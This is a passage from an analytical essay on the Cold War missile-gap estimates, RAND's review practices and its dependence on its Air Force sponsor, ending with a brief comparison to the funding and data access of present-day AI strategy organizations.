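The Soviet Union was extremely secretive, and until 1960 nobody could photograph more than a small part of it, but missing evidence cannot explain why the American estimates were too high rather than too low. British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from very similar, perhaps identical, raw evidence, so the difference probably lay in the two countries' assumptions. General skill does not explain it, because British estimates of Soviet medium-range missiles were relatively poor for most of the same period.

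The worst-case reasoning that critics often blame fairly describes the Air Force's position but only partly describes the joint estimate. For the Air Force, Walsh began with the most dangerous goal he could attribute to Soviet leaders, then assumed they would have the missiles to achieve it. The agencies behind the joint estimate rejected the largest program they considered and wrote that Soviet leaders might expect the United States to spoil such an effort by keeping bombers in the air. Their worse mistake was to assume that Soviet planners would see the same opportunity in 1961 that American analysts saw, and would use the missile they already had to take it.

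High estimates helped the Air Force argue for a larger force, because more Soviet missiles meant more targets for SAC to attack and more losses to replace. Kaplan thinks that senior officers accepted RAND's warnings about vulnerability partly because a force that expects to lose bombers on the ground can ask for extra ones. The Air Force consistently gave the highest forecasts. In June 1961, after most of the other agencies had sharply reduced theirs, it still predicted 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by 1966.

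The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, since they competed with the Air Force for money. Their forecast of 50 was the closest to the truth, though still more than twelve times the actual number, but other officials had discounted it as self-serving. Service interest explains the order of the forecasts quite well, but not why the CIA and the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also gave figures that were far too high.

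Party politics had more effect on what the public believed than on the secret estimates. Democrats attacked Eisenhower over the gap in 1959 and 1960, and John F. Kennedy used it in his presidential campaign. Their numbers came from the agencies' own 1957 estimates. When the agencies began to lower those estimates, the Senate treated the change as a political trick. That must have made it harder for analysts to lower them further without overwhelming proof.

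Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and he later boasted that its factories turned out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. CIA analysts wrote papers in January and June 1959 that accepted the claim of mass production as fact, and the next year's estimate assumed that a factory was already producing missiles.

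By September 1961 the agencies recognized that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", as they wrote in the *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the Office of the Historian. But Khrushchev had never said how many missiles he had, and the agencies had worked out the figures of 140 and 200 themselves.

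## How the institutes dealt with being wrong

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was working in the Pentagon in September 1961 when he saw the new estimate of Soviet missiles. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he writes that RAND took months or years to accept what the estimate meant, if it ever did. Most of his colleagues kept studying the vulnerability of Strategic Air Command's bombers much as before. They asked whether the estimate was reliable and whether it mattered for the years ahead. Ellsberg knew nobody who considered rethinking the planned American buildup.

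Some of their doubt was reasonable. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that only a handful of people at RAND had clearance for the satellite program. He had none, and learned the figure only because someone in the Pentagon broke the rules. He could not tell his colleagues without risking everyone's access. RAND's analysts therefore heard that most of the expected missiles did not exist but could not see the photographs.

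Ellsberg is also a single witness recalling events from more than fifty years earlier, and his memory for figures is imperfect. He put the CIA's figure for 1961 at about 120 missiles, but the declassified estimate from that June gives 50 to 100. He remembers the September estimate as four missiles, and The American Prospect (1994) gives the same number, but the estimate itself gives 10 to 25. Four is the number of launchers that later analysis found. These errors barely affect his argument, but they are a reason to be cautious about his account of his colleagues' reactions, which is much harder to check.

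### The argument from four missiles

Ellsberg believes the correction invalidated virtually all the classified studies he had read or worked on. His argument has five steps:

1. RAND and the Air Force believed that Soviet leaders wanted to dominate the world, as Hitler had, and that the United States was the main obstacle.
2. Leaders with that aim would want enough missiles to disarm SAC as early as possible.
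3. Their only good opportunity was between about 1959 and 1962, because the United States would then have many missiles in silos and submarines.
4. They could have built many ICBMs in that time, since they had tested their first in 1957.
5. They built four, which for this purpose was the same as building none.

Ellsberg concludes that the first belief was false and that RAND had been working with great urgency on the wrong problem.

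The fourth step can be challenged, because the first Soviet ICBM was so awkward that Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one. Ellsberg answers that they could have deployed it anyway. He is probably right that a government desperate to disarm SAC before 1963 would not have waited. The four missiles are therefore strong evidence against a Soviet plan for an early surprise attack.

They are weaker evidence about Soviet aims in general. Ellsberg thinks they also undermine the idea that Soviet leaders were eager to take over Western Europe, but the Soviet Union was deploying many shorter-range missiles that could hit Europe. According to *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter 1974), American forecasts for 1963 underestimated those missiles by roughly as much as they overestimated ICBMs.

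### Did the bombers need protection anyway?

One reply to Ellsberg is that a country should protect its retaliatory force however many missiles its rival has. RAND's 1956 study had already put the survival of SAC ahead of missile counts, and Wohlstetter did so again around 1960 in a memorandum on John F. Kennedy's defense speeches (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Ellsberg knew this argument and answers that the United States never had a "deterrent gap" either.

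Wohlstetter's reply defends the general direction of RAND's advice well. Silos, better warning and firmer control of weapons are useful against bombers and submarines as well as ICBMs. But the reply does not justify the urgency of RAND's work or settle how much the country should have spent, since both depended heavily on the missile count.

The memorandum also advised Kennedy to be vaguer about dates. In 1958 Kennedy had said the gap would begin in 1960, and by 1960 he was saying the danger would become critical in 1961, 1962 or 1963. Wohlstetter noticed that speakers who named a year kept having to postpone it. He suggested talking instead about a less precise period, "continuing indefinitely to require ingenuity and effort". This was sensible advice for a candidate, and Wohlstetter sincerely believed the problem was permanent. However, a warning without a date or a number cannot turn out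 wrong, so its author has no occasion to reconsider.

The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended the old fears of a gap as a form of insurance. In a comment published alongside Wohlstetter's *Rivals, but No "Race"* in 1974, he recalled that about 30 percent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960. He compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with three of ten chambers loaded.

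The comparison exaggerates the danger. The share of analysts who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true, and a Soviet lead would have destroyed the United States only if Soviet leaders had used it. If the chance of a gap was 30 percent and the chance that the Soviet Union would then attack was 5 percent, the risk of an attack made possible by the gap was 1.5 percent. That risk still justifies a large premium, so Alsop's basic point holds.

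But some kinds of insurance create risks. Wohlstetter himself warned in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that greater alertness, dispersal and mobility would make an accidental war somewhat more likely. He also thought that poorly protected missiles close to the Soviet Union might provoke an attack, because they would be useful mainly for striking first. Putting existing missiles in silos is therefore better insurance than buying large numbers of new ones.

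The correction should have affected the number of new missiles most. By Ellsberg's account, the Air Force had wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles, the new American ICBM. McNamara thought he could not justify more than about 400, but he settled on 1,000 because he feared a revolt in Congress. Ellsberg also cites Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence official who served on a group that reviewed American plans after the new estimates. The group decided that the planned forces were large enough, but nobody asked whether they were too large.

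### The Soviet buildup that came later

RAND's studies had warned of a Soviet attack that would leave the United States unable to retaliate. Another defense of the studies is that they were only a few years early. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs by 1964 or 1965 and 570 by mid-1967, and its submarines were acquiring longer-range missiles. By then it could certainly have devastated the United States, but many American missiles had been protected in silos or hidden at sea since the mid-1960s.

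The old fear returned in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, the former defense official Paul Nitze worried from 1975 that the large Soviet SS-18 missile could destroy the whole Minuteman force. Others called this danger the "window of vulnerability".

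Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had again seriously overestimated Soviet ICBMs and that the window never existed. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet arsenal at as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union roughly matched the American total of about 2,200 and was adding about 500 a year. At that rate it would have had about 7,200 ten years later, around half the highest projection.

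The Soviet Union did acquire a huge missile force, but it never gained the ability to disarm the United States. RAND's supporters can fairly say that this was partly because the United States had protected its weapons. Any warning that people act on is hard to judge, since successful prevention and an exaggerated danger can look the same afterward. Prevention doesn't explain why the warnings about 1961 didn't come true, though, because the Soviet Union had decided against a large early force for reasons of its own.

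### When the estimates were too low

By 1974 many critics of the nuclear buildup were citing the missile gap as typical, arguing that American officials habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and then built weapons to match. Wohlstetter, by then a professor at the University of Chicago, tested this claim against 51 predictions of Soviet deployments that two Secretaries of Defense had made between 1962 and 1971. Most of the predictions gave a low and a high figure. He left out short-range predictions that mainly covered launchers already under construction.

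| Soviet force | Predictions | Average of middle prediction ÷ actual | Average of high prediction ÷ actual | High predictions above actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 2 |

The middle of the predicted range was too high in only two of 51 cases. The errors look even larger for missiles that the Soviet Union had not yet started to build. For these, the actual increase in ICBMs averaged three times the middle prediction.

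Wohlstetter argued that officials had overcorrected. Before 1957 they had expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did. After Sputnik they expected too many missiles, and after the embarrassment of the missile gap they expected too few. They also assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with about 200 missiles, the number that American supporters of minimum deterrence thought sufficient. In April 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as the American one, but it later built a larger one.

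Morton Halperin, a former defense official, and Jeremy Stone, who directed the Federation of American Scientists, replied that Wohlstetter had attacked a straw man, since no serious analyst believed that the United States "invariably" overestimated. They added that his one quotation containing the word had no source. They also accused him of choosing favorable data. He had counted missiles and bombers but ignored the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the arrival of Soviet MIRVs. Officials had expected both too early, along with Chinese ICBMs, and had overestimated Soviet missile defenses. Halperin and Stone argued that these particular errors had served to justify new American weapons.

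Nitze, who mostly agreed with Wohlstetter, gave a similar example. He recalled an estimate that the Soviet Union would deploy about 2,000 long-range anti-missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

Halperin and Stone saw a pattern in these mistakes. Americans were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent a new weapon, then too quick to assume that it could easily mass-produce it, and finally surprised by how long production continued. The pattern fits both the missile gap and Wohlstetter's figures. It suggests that forecasters should keep separate records for when a technology will first work, how fast it will spread, and how far it will eventually go.

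Wohlstetter's figures refute the claim that officials always overestimated. But the 51 predictions he examined are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because officials repeatedly misjudged the same few Soviet programs. He was also evaluating Secretaries of Defense, and his record begins after RAND's studies of the 1950s, so it cannot show whether RAND had learned anything from those studies.

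Another critic, the former defense official Paul C. Warnke, did not dispute the figures. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), written by his grandson, describes how he compared the United States and the Soviet Union to apes on a treadmill and thought that seeking nuclear superiority was futile, whoever was ahead. He wanted the United States to suspend many of its new programs and see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. He and Wohlstetter disagreed about what the missiles were for, so a better count could not have settled their dispute.

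### Leon Gouré's interviews in Vietnam

RAND's best-known error in Vietnam involved interviews that its own staff could read. In 1964 it began interviewing prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam, about their motives and morale. The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, found the Viet Cong disciplined and committed. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, then took over the project and concluded that bombing was wearing down the Viet Cong's morale and that more bombing might break them.

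Gouré was a charming and persuasive speaker, and he briefed senior military and civilian officials. Colleagues at RAND objected that he was reading too much into the interviews. One of them, Konrad Kellen, studied the transcripts and correctly concluded the opposite, that the enemy was unlikely to give up. Gouré's briefings probably did more to encourage officials who already wanted to bomb than to change anyone's mind, but they made a failing policy look scientifically supported.

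Defectors are also a poor sample of an army. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fighters are demoralized, and 20 percent of them defect, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Interviewers will then meet 20 demoralized defectors and 9 others, so about 69 percent of the people they interview will be demoralized, although only 10 percent of the fighters were.

More internal criticism would not have been enough, because RAND already had people who could see the mistake. Officials heard Gouré's interpretation early and in person, while the objections reached them late or not at all. Wohlstetter had also spread his work on bomber bases through briefings, long before the full report. Briefings can influence policy quickly, but they can also reach officials before the advice has gone through the review meant to make it reliable. RAND eventually examined the episode in public in 2010, when it published a long and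 often critical history of its work in Southeast Asia by Mai Elliott, who had worked on the interviews in Saigon.

### The missile defense dispute

In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect Minuteman silos from Soviet missiles. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading opponent, calculated that without Safeguard about a quarter of the Minuteman force would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter, who supported the system, put the figure at about 5 percent.

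The disagreement was partly over whether the attacker could replace missiles that failed at launch. Suppose he has 1,500 warheads for 1,000 silos, a fifth of the warheads fail, and each one that arrives has a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo. If he has to assign every warhead in advance, about 150 silos survive. If he can see which ones have failed and send others in their place, only about 40 do.

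Wohlstetter complained about the opponents' conduct to the Operations Research Society of America, a predecessor of INFORMS. In 1971 a committee of the society upheld most of his complaints and found some of the opponents' analysis misleading or wrong. It also published guidelines for analysts in public debates. Rathjens and his colleagues had declined to cooperate. They objected that the society had no right to judge them and that it had ignored the larger question of whether Safeguard would work. Some of the society's members also thought it should have stayed out of the dispute.

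An outside body that rechecks both sides' calculations is a good idea, and few policy disputes get one. But this committee mainly examined questions that one side had raised. Also, Wohlstetter could be right about how many silos a given Soviet force would destroy even though the government was wrong about when that force would exist. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said that Soviet missiles might carry MIRVs by mid-1971 and be very dangerous to silos by the middle of the decade. The Soviet Union first deployed a missile with MIRVs in 1974.

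### What RAND's reviewers could catch

RAND's "murder boards" and combative comments on drafts were serious checks. They were good at catching errors a clever colleague could find by reading the report, such as a bad formula or an unfair comparison. They worked less well when the reviewers lacked the relevant facts or shared the author's beliefs.

| Error | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Paxson's study ignored the shortage of fissile material | Someone who knew the size of the stockpile, which was a closely guarded secret |
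| RAND's studies considered attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs | Someone who had seen the other agencies' dissents or, later, the satellite photographs |
| Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed that Soviet leaders would attack if they were confident of success | Someone who doubted that Soviet leaders thought this way |
| Gouré thought the Viet Cong were close to breaking | Anyone who read the transcripts carefully, as Kellen did |

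Adding reviewers helps only if they can make different mistakes. If five reviewers each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one notices it is about 97 percent. But five reviewers who all rely on the same Air Force estimate may be no more likely than one to notice the error.

RAND's staff came from many disciplines, but they agreed about the Cold War. Alex Abella's history of RAND, quoted by Prasad and Schneider, says that RAND gave recruits no ideological test because "none was needed". Ellsberg says that he and his colleagues all thought of Soviet leaders as Hitler with nuclear weapons. A panel that shared these views would challenge a colleague's arithmetic more readily than his view of the Soviet Union.

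RAND had material for a different view. In one of its political games, the Soviet team had strengthened its forces while conducting a peaceful foreign policy. RAND could easily have asked the social scientists who ran those games to challenge each study of a surprise attack by arguing that Soviet leaders would not want to launch one. Secrecy was harder to overcome, because RAND could not give its reviewers evidence that the government withheld from RAND. It could at least have listed the figures it could not check and shown how far each one could fall before the recommendation changed.

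### Rehearsing the admission

Eli Tyre, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, has used Ellsberg's account to urge AI safety researchers to practice admitting error. He thinks RAND failed to notice its mistaken belief, admit it plainly and rebuild its plans. He suggests that researchers imagine how they would respond if one of their central assumptions proved wrong. One of his examples is a strong argument against the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal.

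Tyre calls the history weak evidence and says that his wider search for the strategists' errors of reasoning was less fruitful than he had hoped. He also thinks that many people around him have already changed their minds about something important. After further reading, he rejects as implausible Ellsberg's suspicion that Kennedy had still not absorbed the true missile balance by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

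His caution is justified. Ellsberg's colleagues could not see the evidence, and some of their advice was sound regardless of the number of missiles, so their reaction was less stubborn than it appears. Rehearsal would probably work better in writing. A group that wants stricter security because it expects spies to steal a leading AI model within two years could record now what it will conclude if no theft comes to light. It might decide to look for blocked attempts, which would suggest that the danger was real and the security worked. If it found none, it would lower its estimate of the danger. AI forecasters who publish dated predictions and later grade them already do part of this, but a strategy group also needs to write down which recommendations it would withdraw.

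## How sponsors paid the institutes and tested their independence

The Air Force supplied most of RAND's money and many of the figures it used, and it stood to gain from high counts of Soviet missiles. RAND nevertheless called itself independent. That claim is too vague to check as it stands, so this section splits it into five questions that contracts, budgets and careers help to answer. The table describes RAND's position until about 1962.

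| Question | RAND's position |
|---|---|
| Who picks the research questions? | Largely RAND, usually after discussion with the Air Force |
| Who controls the data? | The Air Force, the intelligence agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Who may publish? | RAND, as long as the work was not secret |
| Who can end the money? | The Air Force, although it also needed RAND |
| Where do staff go next? | The Pentagon, NASA, aerospace companies and universities |

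An institute can do well on one of these and badly on another. RAND's analysts were free to study Soviet missiles, but after 1958 the CIA stopped showing them the joint estimates of their number. The analysts could publish books and articles, but secrecy kept much of their work from outside critics. The report of a 1957 RAND study of civil defense, led by Herman Kahn, was still secret when Hounshell wrote about it forty years later. Kahn also hinted in a 1958 paper on shelters that one of RAND's managers disliked letting the paper circulate outside the Air Force.

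### What the Air Force paid for

The contract described Project RAND as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would give the Air Force independent, objective analyses. Because the program was continuing, RAND did not have to sell the Air Force each study separately. Besides its interest-free loan, the Ford Foundation promised commercial lenders that it would stand behind RAND's credit, which let RAND put up its own building in Santa Monica. This made RAND a more permanent organization, but it still needed the Air Force to pay for research.

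Published figures for the Air Force's share of RAND's work and funding seem to conflict. Prasad and Schneider, citing Bruce Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966), write that Air Force contracts made up 56 percent of RAND's work in the 1950s and other sponsors 7 percent. They also write that the Air Force's share of outside funding fell from 95 percent when RAND started to 68 percent in 1959.

The 56 percent is the Air Force's share of all RAND's work over a decade, while the 95 and 68 percent are its shares of the money from outside sponsors at two dates. If the 56 percent falls entirely within the 63 percent of work that had a sponsor, the Air Force's share of sponsored work was about 89 percent. That fits a decline from 95 to 68 percent if most of the decline came late in the decade.

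Most of the other 37 percent was probably research that RAND chose but the Air Force's broad contract paid for. Prasad and Schneider describe it as basic research that RAND chose for itself and paid for out of its profits, but that would have required a profit of about 59 percent on top of the costs of its sponsored work, which is hard to believe of a nonprofit working for the government. If the Air Force did pay for it, RAND really was free to pick its subjects, but only as long as the Air Force kept paying without specifying what it wanted.

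Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS, chaired RAND's board for much of the 1960s. In an interview for Columbia University, he recalled that the Air Force had funded RAND "almost exclusively" for many years. He wanted a separate fund, similar to an endowment, for studies that did not interest the Air Force. By his time, RAND generally discussed its own ideas for studies with the Air Force so that it knew how RAND was spending its money. These discussions probably discouraged some proposals before anyone wrote them down, even if RAND was not asking permission.

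### Polaris, the B-70 and the budget freeze

RAND sometimes gave the Air Force answers it did not want. According to Prasad and Schneider, the Air Force commissioned a study to show that Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, was inferior to bombers for delivering nuclear weapons. RAND found Polaris superior. In 1959 another RAND study challenged the B-70, a very fast bomber the Air Force wanted to build. These are good signs of independence, because the first finding helped the Air Force's main rival for money and the second threatened one of its favorite projects.

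The Air Force froze RAND's budget the same year. Prasad and Schneider presume it did so partly because of these disputes and partly because its own budget was shrinking. The timing suggests punishment, but if the Air Force's budget was falling, a freeze gave RAND a growing share of it. It would help to know whether the Air Force was more generous that year to contractors whose findings it liked.

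Studies that RAND softened or never started would leave less trace than an open quarrel. One known case is its 1956 proposal for a satellite that returned film to Earth, which RAND withdrew after the Air Force objected. Carl Builder, a longtime RAND analyst, writes in RAND's anniversary volume that people with radical ideas had to get past skeptical colleagues and "a nervous management" before they could argue with the Air Force. He thought the managers' concern about challenging clients was sometimes justified. His admission that RAND resisted such ideas internally is fairly believable because it appears in a book celebrating RAND's partnership with the Air Force.

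### The Senate votes against surrender

In August 1958 RAND got into trouble with Congress over Paul Kecskemeti's book *Strategic Surrender*, which was mostly a history of how modern wars had ended. According to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), a closing chapter argued that under certain conditions the threat of a nuclear attack alone might lead a country to surrender.

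Thomas Phillips, a retired Army general, reported in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that three nonprofit agencies were studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack, and that one of them was considering when it would be better to surrender. Senator Stuart Symington put the article in the *Congressional Record*, mainly to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defenses. But Senator Richard Russell of Georgia was outraged by the idea of a study of surrender, and proposed to forbid the government to pay for one.

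Many people assumed the offending study was RAND's book. Phillips later explained in *More About Strategic Surrender* that he had meant a study by a different agency, which he did not name. He said it was the broad study of all-out war that a Defense Department official had described to senators, and that it covered the conditions under which either country might have to surrender. He had mentioned RAND's book only as "a straw in the wind", although he thought its argument applied to the United States as much as to an enemy.

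Senators worried that voting against Russell's amendment would look like a willingness to surrender, and that voting for it would imply someone had been planning to surrender. Senator Richard Neuberger asked whether they would also ban spending on green paint if a newspaper reported that the president planned to paint the White House green. The amendment passed by 88 votes to 2, with support from several senators who thought it unnecessary.

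The ban on surrender studies was part of a spending law enacted on August 27, 1958, though Prasad and Schneider call it a resolution. It is still in the U.S. Code's *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations* (2016). It covers any study of "when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender, and stops the government from paying the salary of an official who commissions one. Russell said he did not mind research on past surrenders, so Kecskemeti's history would probably still have been legal. Kahn continued to write about how a nuclear war might end before it killed everyone.

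The affair probably affected RAND's managers more than the law did. Prasad and Schneider argue that the managers now had to consider how politicians might misrepresent a study and threaten RAND's funding. This is plausible, although they do not name any study that RAND dropped as a result. Judging independence only by the contract would miss this kind of pressure. RAND would still have depended on Congress, which voted the Air Force's money, even if the Air Force had been perfectly tolerant.

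### Former colleagues become clients

After 1961 the Air Force had to deal with former RAND staff at the Pentagon as well as with RAND itself. Charles Hitch was comptroller, and Henry Rowen was a deputy assistant secretary in the office for international security affairs. Prasad and Schneider list both offices among the new clients RAND found when it sought money outside the Air Force. RAND was therefore advising the Air Force while working for the officials who decided whether the Air Force got what it asked for.

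An Air Force officer who wanted a new bomber had good reason to show RAND his data, because RAND might improve the plan. But he now also had reason to hide any weaknesses, because RAND's analysts might work for the comptroller the next year. McNamara soon cut the B-70 back to a research program, which probably made the officer more wary. RAND had not necessarily betrayed a confidence, since the Air Force already knew about RAND's earlier criticism of the B-70, but a sponsor that fears a leak may share less.

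People also moved from government to the institutes. Time's *Top Hand at Rand* reported that Rowen, most recently an assistant director of the Bureau of the Budget, would return from Washington to replace Franklin Collbohm, RAND's president since 1948. People with such careers know what officials need and how to get a study read. But an analyst who hopes for a job in the Pentagon also has a reason to avoid annoying the next secretary, and contract terms can't remove that incentive.

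### The Army replaces its institute and the Air Force backs down

Within about a year, the Army and the Air Force each tried to get more control over their main institute, with opposite results. The Army's Operations Research Office (ORO) still wanted to study far more than the supply problems that mainly interested the Army, including important questions such as how many Americans a nuclear attack might kill. By 1958 its director, Ellis Johnson, was telling a House subcommittee that the number might be between 15 million and 90 million, depending on the attack and the defenses.

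In 1961 the Army ended its ORO contract with Johns Hopkins University. By December, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* listed a new Army nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation. The long dispute over which subjects ORO studied probably contributed to the Army's decision. The Army clearly still wanted civilian analysts, because it replaced ORO at once with a similar organization.

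In the spring of 1962, when Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside advisers, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein in RAND. Collbohm replied that the Air Force must either give RAND what it wanted or close it immediately. Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, listened to Collbohm for more than an hour. In an April 28 memorandum quoted by Hounshell, Golden wrote that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head" because the Air Force could not risk endangering the national interest.

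Collbohm's threat to shut RAND down worked because the Air Force had come to depend on RAND and did not think it could quickly replace it. RAND's other clients probably do not explain why it won, since he was not threatening to carry on without the Air Force. The Army evidently thought it could replace ORO. A reputation for being indispensable may therefore have protected RAND better than any wording in its contract, but an institute has to earn that reputation and can easily lose it.

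### The Bell Report and the rules that followed

Two days after Golden wrote his memorandum, President Kennedy received the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell. McNamara also signed it. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year before the Second World War to more than $10 billion, and about 80 percent of the money went to organizations outside the government. The Bell Report supported continuing this arrangement but expressed concern that officials were losing control. It said the Defense Department in particular had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors do the work of government managers.

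They proposed making the government a better customer. They wanted full-time officials to decide what research to buy and to judge the results, which required the government to have its own scientists and pay higher salaries. They also wanted to prevent an adviser from recommending a weapon and then bidding to build it, and they pointed out that nonprofits can have conflicts of interest too, since their managers want the organization to survive and grow.

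The 1962 Bell Report recommended that the government not discourage organizations like RAND from serving several clients. It described their main advantage as "the detached quality and objectivity of their work", which close control by one agency might damage. But it considered organizations like the Aerospace Corporation, which helped the Air Force manage its missile and space programs, useful for the time being mainly as agents of one client.

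The Bell Report also defended paying nonprofits a fee on top of their costs. The fee could help an organization get through a bad year and pay for research that the staff chose themselves. Good scientists might leave without the chance to do such research. Each agency would negotiate the amount. In 1969, Congress's auditors at the GAO still considered the purpose, size and use of these fees a major issue. They also noted that nobody had acted on the report's idea of government research institutes with their own boards and considerable independence.

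The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* sets the current rules, which still follow the old exchange. An FFRDC gets a long relationship with its sponsor and special access to data, but may not use them to compete with private companies. The regulation favors long relationships because they help a center attract good staff and understand its sponsor's needs. The center must also be objective, be free of conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may work for other clients only when private companies cannot do the work.

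These terms help most with access to data and stable funding. They help less with the choice of questions, because a sponsor can honor a long relationship and still ask only for studies it expects to like. The regulation's statement of policy does not mention publication or where a center's employees may work next. Separate Pentagon rules bar funding for a center with a trustee on the board of a company that has a defense contract, unless the Pentagon has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy.

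The wording of the federal rules is now changing. The Pentagon has used a revised text since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) keeps separate sections on agreements with sponsors, reviewing and closing centers, and limiting new ones. In September 2026 the government proposed making a revision permanent, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

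A center can also lose its special status because companies have learned to do its work. RAND created the System Development Corporation in 1956 to write air defense software, which no company could do at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers* (1984) describes how the Air Force ended the arrangement in the early 1960s, once commercial software firms had appeared, and made the corporation compete for contracts. In 1977 the Pentagon reviewed all its centers and removed several more, leaving six.

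### Did more clients make RAND freer?

The Bell Report expected RAND to be more objective if it had several clients. One reason is that a cut by any one client would then remove a smaller share of its funding. When the Air Force supplied 95 percent of RAND's outside funding, cutting its contract by a fifth would have removed 19 percent of that funding. At the Air Force's 1959 share of 68 percent, the same cut would have removed about 14 percent, a smaller loss but still enough to frighten a manager.

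A second client can also give an institute data that the first lacks. RAND's physicists at first had trouble getting information from the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear research. After the Korean War began, the commission became their department's main funder and gave them access to its secrets. In 1954 Bruno Augenstein, a RAND engineer, used early data on the hydrogen bomb to show that it would be light and powerful enough to make an inaccurate long-range missile worth building. This was one of RAND's most useful pieces of advice to the Air Force, and it depended on another agency's data. But the commission's secrecy rules eventually isolated the physicists from the rest of RAND, which weakened the collaboration between specialists in different fields that RAND was known for.

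Prasad and Schneider think diversification made RAND cautious and ordinary. In their account, clients differed in the standard of work they wanted and in how far they tolerated RAND's informal ways. Scheduling researchers and arranging new contracts became harder, and administration became more expensive. RAND also moved into subjects where it had less freedom. In 1965 Collbohm turned down a federal request for research on teaching because he wanted RAND to stay with military work, but the board disagreed and eventually pushed him out. By 1972 nearly half of RAND's projects concerned social questions.

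RAND came under local political pressure when Mayor John Lindsay asked it to help improve New York City's police department. It found that when officers were charged with committing a crime or abusing a citizen, fewer than 5 percent of the cases ended in anything worse than a reprimand. Someone leaked the findings to *The New York Times*, and many officers decided that RAND was speaking for the mayor. Under pressure from the police unions, RAND retracted its proposals. The Air Force had also disliked some of RAND's findings, but its officers could not strike or campaign against a mayor.

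This is good evidence that city politics made RAND's work harder, but it doesn't show that having many clients caused its decline. RAND would have faced the same unions if New York had been its only client. At about the same time, RAND lost many of its early leaders, the Pentagon reduced its support for basic research, and NASA and other new agencies hired away some of RAND's space researchers. The Air Force had also built up its own technical staff. Even with a single client, RAND probably could not have repeated the discoveries of its first fifteen years. Its managers were already nervous in the 1950s, when nearly all the money came from the Air Force.

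Diversification can therefore make an institute less dependent on any one sponsor while giving it less choice over its research. Suppose an institute has one sponsor that pays $10 million a year for work on air power and lets the staff choose the studies. It then replaces that sponsor with ten clients that each pay $1 million a year for a report on a set question. The institute can now survive losing any one client, but its staff no longer choose what to study. The Bell Report described a similar problem at universities, where it judged that support for broad programs often produced better research than money tied to a single project.

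An institute's clients also need to have different interests. RAND's new customers in McNamara's Pentagon reduced its dependence on the Air Force, but they all answered to the same secretary, so RAND's funding was less diverse than it looked. A city government or a foundation might have known much less about bombers, but its money would have better protected RAND against the Pentagon's displeasure.

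RAND eventually kept some of both arrangements. It had already helped set up a smaller nonprofit, Analytic Services, to answer the Air Force's short-term questions, which left RAND more time for long-range work. In the 1970s it put its Air Force research into a separate division, Project Air Force, and created other divisions for the rest of its security work and for domestic research. Project Air Force kept the long relationship with the Air Force and the special access, while the rest of RAND could look for other clients.

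## Who pays AI strategy organizations and who gives them access

RAND at first depended on the Air Force for both money and information. Organizations that study AI usually get their money from foundations and rich individuals, but they get much of their evidence from AI companies. An organization can therefore refuse all payment from AI companies and still need their permission to do its work.

The table applies the five questions about RAND's independence to five current organizations. The answers are simplified because most of these organizations have several arrangements at once.

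| Body | Who picks the questions? | Who controls the data? | Who may publish? | Who can end the money? | Where do staff go next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's AI work | RAND for gifts, usually with the client for contracts | Government clients and AI companies, apart from public data | RAND, unless the work is secret | Coefficient Giving, other donors, government clients | Often government |
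| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | The center | Mostly public sources | The center | A few foundations | The White House, RAND |
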